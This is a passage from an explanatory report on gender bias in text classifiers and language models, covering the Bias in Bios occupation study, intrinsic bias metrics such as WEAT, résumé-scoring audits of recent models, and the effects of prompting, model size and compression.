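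The failure of reweighting is surprising because the method should make men's tweets with a mention count as much in total as their other tweets. It should give those with a mention a weight of 0.5 / 0.8 = 0.625 and the others a weight of 0.5 / 0.2 = 2.5. Liu and colleagues argue that uniform weights are unsuitable because not every tweet contains cues to its author's group. However, on another task in the study, one network's results with and without reweighting are identical to two decimal places on all five published measures. The weights apparently had no effect there, so reweighting may have failed because of how the researchers applied it.

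### Predicting occupations from biographies

De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues (2019), in *Bias in Bios*, studied a shortcut that arises without deliberate skew in the data. They collected 397,340 online biographies of people in 28 occupations, ranging from 118,400 professors to 1,406 rappers. They removed the first sentence of each biography, which states the occupation, and trained classifiers to predict the occupation from the rest. They took each person's gender from the pronouns in the biography, so the groups are based on whom the text describes rather than who wrote it, although many people probably wrote their own biographies.

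For each occupation, De-Arteaga and colleagues subtracted each classifier's sensitivity for men from its sensitivity for women. Sensitivity tended to be lower for whichever gender was the minority in the occupation. The correlation between this gap and the share of women in the occupation was above 0.8 for all three classifiers.

| Classifier | Correlation with names and pronouns | Correlation without them | Predictions changed by swapping gendered words |
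|---|---|---|---|
| Regression on single words | 0.85 | 0.74 | 5.5% |
| Regression on word embeddings | 0.86 | 0.71 | 12.2% |
| Recurrent network | 0.82 | 0.74 | 4.6% |

For the last column, the researchers deleted first names and swapped words such as "he" and "she". They changed nothing else in the biographies, so these words caused the different predictions. Among the biographies that the single-word classifier got right only after the swap, it had originally labelled 14.7% of the female rappers as models and 7.1% of the male paralegals as attorneys.

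A pronoun is useful evidence about an occupation, which is why the classifiers learn to use it. Women were 14.6% of the surgeons in the test data. Suppose that half of all physicians are women, and that the rest of a biography fits a surgeon and a physician equally well:

- chance of "surgeon" after "she" = 14.6 / (14.6 + 50) = 23%
- chance of "surgeon" after "he" = 85.4 / (85.4 + 50) = 63%

A classifier that uses the pronoun labels the woman a physician and the man a surgeon. It makes fewer errors overall than one that ignores the pronoun, but it misclassifies every female surgeon with a biography like this. It makes these errors even though the pattern in the training data still holds, which was not the case for the flagged comment about being gay.

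### How a minority becomes smaller

The single-word classifier recognised 71% of male surgeons and 54.5% of female ones. A recruiter who used it to find surgeons would see a smaller share of women than there are in the profession:

- women correctly identified = 14.6% × 54.5% = 7.96% of all surgeons
- men correctly identified = 85.4% × 71% = 60.63% of all surgeons
- women's share of those identified = 7.96 / (7.96 + 60.63) = 11.6%

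The number of women per man falls to 54.5 / 71, or 77%, of its original value. If two more stages had the same error rates, the share of women would fall to 9.2% and then 7.2%. De-Arteaga and colleagues simulated ten rounds in which the gap in error rates also widened as the minority shrank. The share keeps falling only if each stage makes new errors, for example because successive employers use different texts about the same people. Running one classifier repeatedly on the same biographies would select the same people each time.

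### What remains without names and pronouns

Removing names and pronouns reduced the sensitivity gaps and left overall accuracy roughly unchanged, but the gaps remained very large in some occupations. The correlations in the table fell only moderately, but they measure how closely the gaps follow the gender balance, not the size of the gaps.

Even without names and pronouns, the text still revealed gender. On a sample with equal numbers of men and women in each occupation, classifiers predicted the person's gender correctly 65.5% to 68.2% of the time. "Women", "husband" and "mother" were among the most informative words. The recurrent network also gave the word "women" more attention, or weight, when names and pronouns were removed. This suggests that it used the word as a substitute for them, though attention is only a rough guide to what determines a prediction.

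De-Arteaga and colleagues say that the remaining differences could come from how men and women present themselves or from different specialisms within an occupation. For instance, if female surgeons more often work in a field that is rare in the classifier's training data, it could fail to identify them as surgeons without using gender. Deleting every word that correlates with gender isn't feasible, because too many ordinary words do.

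### Associations inherited from pretraining

Some of what a classifier learns about gender predates its training on the task. De-Arteaga and colleagues trained the recurrent network on biographies without pronouns, then gave it biographies with them. It gave more attention to "she" than the network trained with pronouns did, even though "she" never appeared in its training biographies. The network used word embeddings learned from other web text, which place "she" close to words such as "woman" and "mother", so what it learned about those words carried over to "she". A developer who removes pronouns from the training texts therefore needs to remove them from new texts too.

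Researchers have tried to measure such associations directly, in the hope of finding biased models before anyone builds a classifier from them. A common test for word embeddings, WEAT, compares how similar words are to male and female terms:

- association of a word = average similarity to male terms − average similarity to female terms
- WEAT score = (average association of one set of words − average association of another set) / standard deviation over both sets

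The score is high if, in the embeddings, words for careers are closer to "he" and words for family are closer to "she". The score measures the embeddings, not the errors of a classifier that uses them.

*Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias* (2020), by Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues, compares WEAT scores with gaps in sensitivity and precision on several tasks and in more than one language. Higher WEAT scores correlated with larger gaps only in very restricted settings, and often there was no correlation or a negative one. The paper advises developers to test the finished application.

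The internal test and the application may have measured different biases because they used different words. *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings* (2024) therefore repeats the comparison with matching words. The correlation became moderate to high for programs that match pronouns to people, but there was still little or none for hate speech detection. Even for the pronoun programs, a WEAT score of zero did not mean equal treatment, because their F1 scores still differed by about 0.1.

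Results for more complex language models are also mixed. *Measuring Fairness with Biased Rulers* (2021) reports that some internal measures correlated strongly with gaps on the biographies and others less so. It compares only five models, so a correlation has to exceed about 0.88 to be significant at the 5% level. *Choose Your Lenses* (2022) re-examines an internal measure that had correlated strongly with error gaps when researchers calculated both from the same dataset. When the measure came from a different dataset, it explained only 2.5% of the variation in the gaps.

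*Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about associations with social status, and notes that changing an internal score can leave a model's behaviour unchanged. In hate speech and occupation classification, an internal score therefore cannot replace counting errors by group.

Weak correlations do not show that pretraining is harmless. A classifier may not use an association that its task does not need, or it may learn a stronger one from the labelled examples. *Downstream bias mitigation is all you need* (2024) measures both pronoun associations and sensitivity gaps on the biographies, and argues for correcting bias later, when developers adapt a model to its task.

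### Opposite gaps in résumé scores

Recent hiring tests often ask language models to rate or choose candidates rather than name their occupations. *Automating inequality?*, published in PNAS in November 2026, is the largest of those discussed here. It follows a plan that Elass (2024) registered with colleagues at Bocconi University in *Generative AI and Labor Market Discrimination*. Six models, including GPT 5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, wrote 35,280 résumés for 98 occupations from instructions that varied the applicant's gender. Models then scored the résumés and recommended salaries.

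The gender gap in scores was close to zero when averaged over all occupations. But in occupations where fewer than 10% of workers are women, female candidates scored about 2.7% lower than male ones, according to Antipov (2026), in *Топовые нейросети поймали на сексизме и занижении зарплат женщинам в ИТ*. Where more than 80% are women, female candidates scored higher by about the same amount. In a simulated shortlist for the most male-dominated occupations, women were 4.8 percentage points less likely than men to be selected.

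These gaps are in scores, not errors. The invented applicants had no true suitability to serve as a reference label, so nobody can calculate how many good candidates of each gender the models rejected. As in the work on biographies, though, the minority gender in an occupation does worse.

The wording of the résumés accounts for part of the gap. Bot Mutiny's *Study Finds Gender Bias in AI Resume Writing and Screening* (2026) reports that the models described women more often as friendly and helpful, and that a classifier identified the intended gender with 81% accuracy even after the researchers removed direct references to it. For real biographies without names and pronouns, the accuracy was 65.5% to 68.2%. The comparison is rough because the texts and classifiers differ, but language models may write in a more gendered way than people do. A lower score for a résumé with weaker wording could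 also be a reasonable judgement of the text.

SMC España's *El uso de la IA en procesos de selección reproduce desigualdades* (2026) quotes Carlos Carrasco Farré, a professor of AI in Toulouse, who thinks earlier studies disagreed because there are gaps in opposite directions. He recommends auditing each occupation separately, which would take more data than the study has. Its 35,280 résumés amount to 60 for each combination of model and occupation, or at most 30 for each gender.

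Earlier results do not all fit his explanation. Brookings' *Gender, race, and intersectional bias in AI resume screening* reports 27 tests with three models and nine occupations. Men's names had the advantage in 14 tests (51.9%) and women's names in 3 (11.1%). The gaps did not consistently follow the gender balance of the workforce, though nine occupations is a small sample for detecting such a pattern.

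The order of candidates can also affect which one a model chooses. Rozado (2026), in *Gender and positional biases in LLM-based hiring decisions*, asked models to choose between two résumés, and most of them tended to choose the one listed first. An auditor who always lists the man first would mistake this tendency for a preference for men.

Age and gender can also interact. Stanford University (2025) describes a study in *Nature* in which ChatGPT wrote résumés for men and women from the same initial information. ChatGPT portrayed the women as younger and less experienced, and gave older men higher ratings. Comparing men with women of all ages could understate the disadvantage of older women.

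### Instructions, model size and compression

Asking a model to be fair is the easiest remedy, but it seems to do little. In the PNAS study, an instruction to be gender-neutral left the gaps almost unchanged. According to SMC España, an instruction to favour women raised their scores by more than 20%, many times the original gap. Antipov reports that more detail about a candidate's education and experience made the résumés less stereotyped but did not remove the bias in scoring. In depression detection, asking the model to be fair had no clear effect.

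How the candidate's gender is indicated also affects the salary a model recommends. When a first name replaced an explicit statement of gender, five of the six models still recommended lower salaries for women in occupations with a large pay gap, but GPT 5.4 recommended higher ones. A developer who tests only one way of indicating gender could therefore be wrong about which gender gets the lower salary when another is used.

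Evidence on model size is harder to interpret, because large and small models usually differ in other ways. In the fake news test described earlier, the most stable model had 14 billion parameters and the least stable had 3 billion. But different companies made the two models, so size may not explain the difference in stability. A fair test would compare models of several sizes from one developer, all trained on the same texts.

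Compression reduces the computing resources a model needs, for example by storing its parameters with fewer digits. It can widen or narrow an error gap. In the earlier example of sad posts, the classifier missed 16% of women's posts and 31% of men's. If compression added random noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 to every score, the classifier would miss 19% of women's and 33% of men's. The gap would shrink from 15 percentage points to 14, even though the classifier had become worse for both groups. If compression instead made the model lose what it had learned about rare expressions that mainly older people use, the error rate for older people would rise much more than for others, with little effect on overall accuracy.
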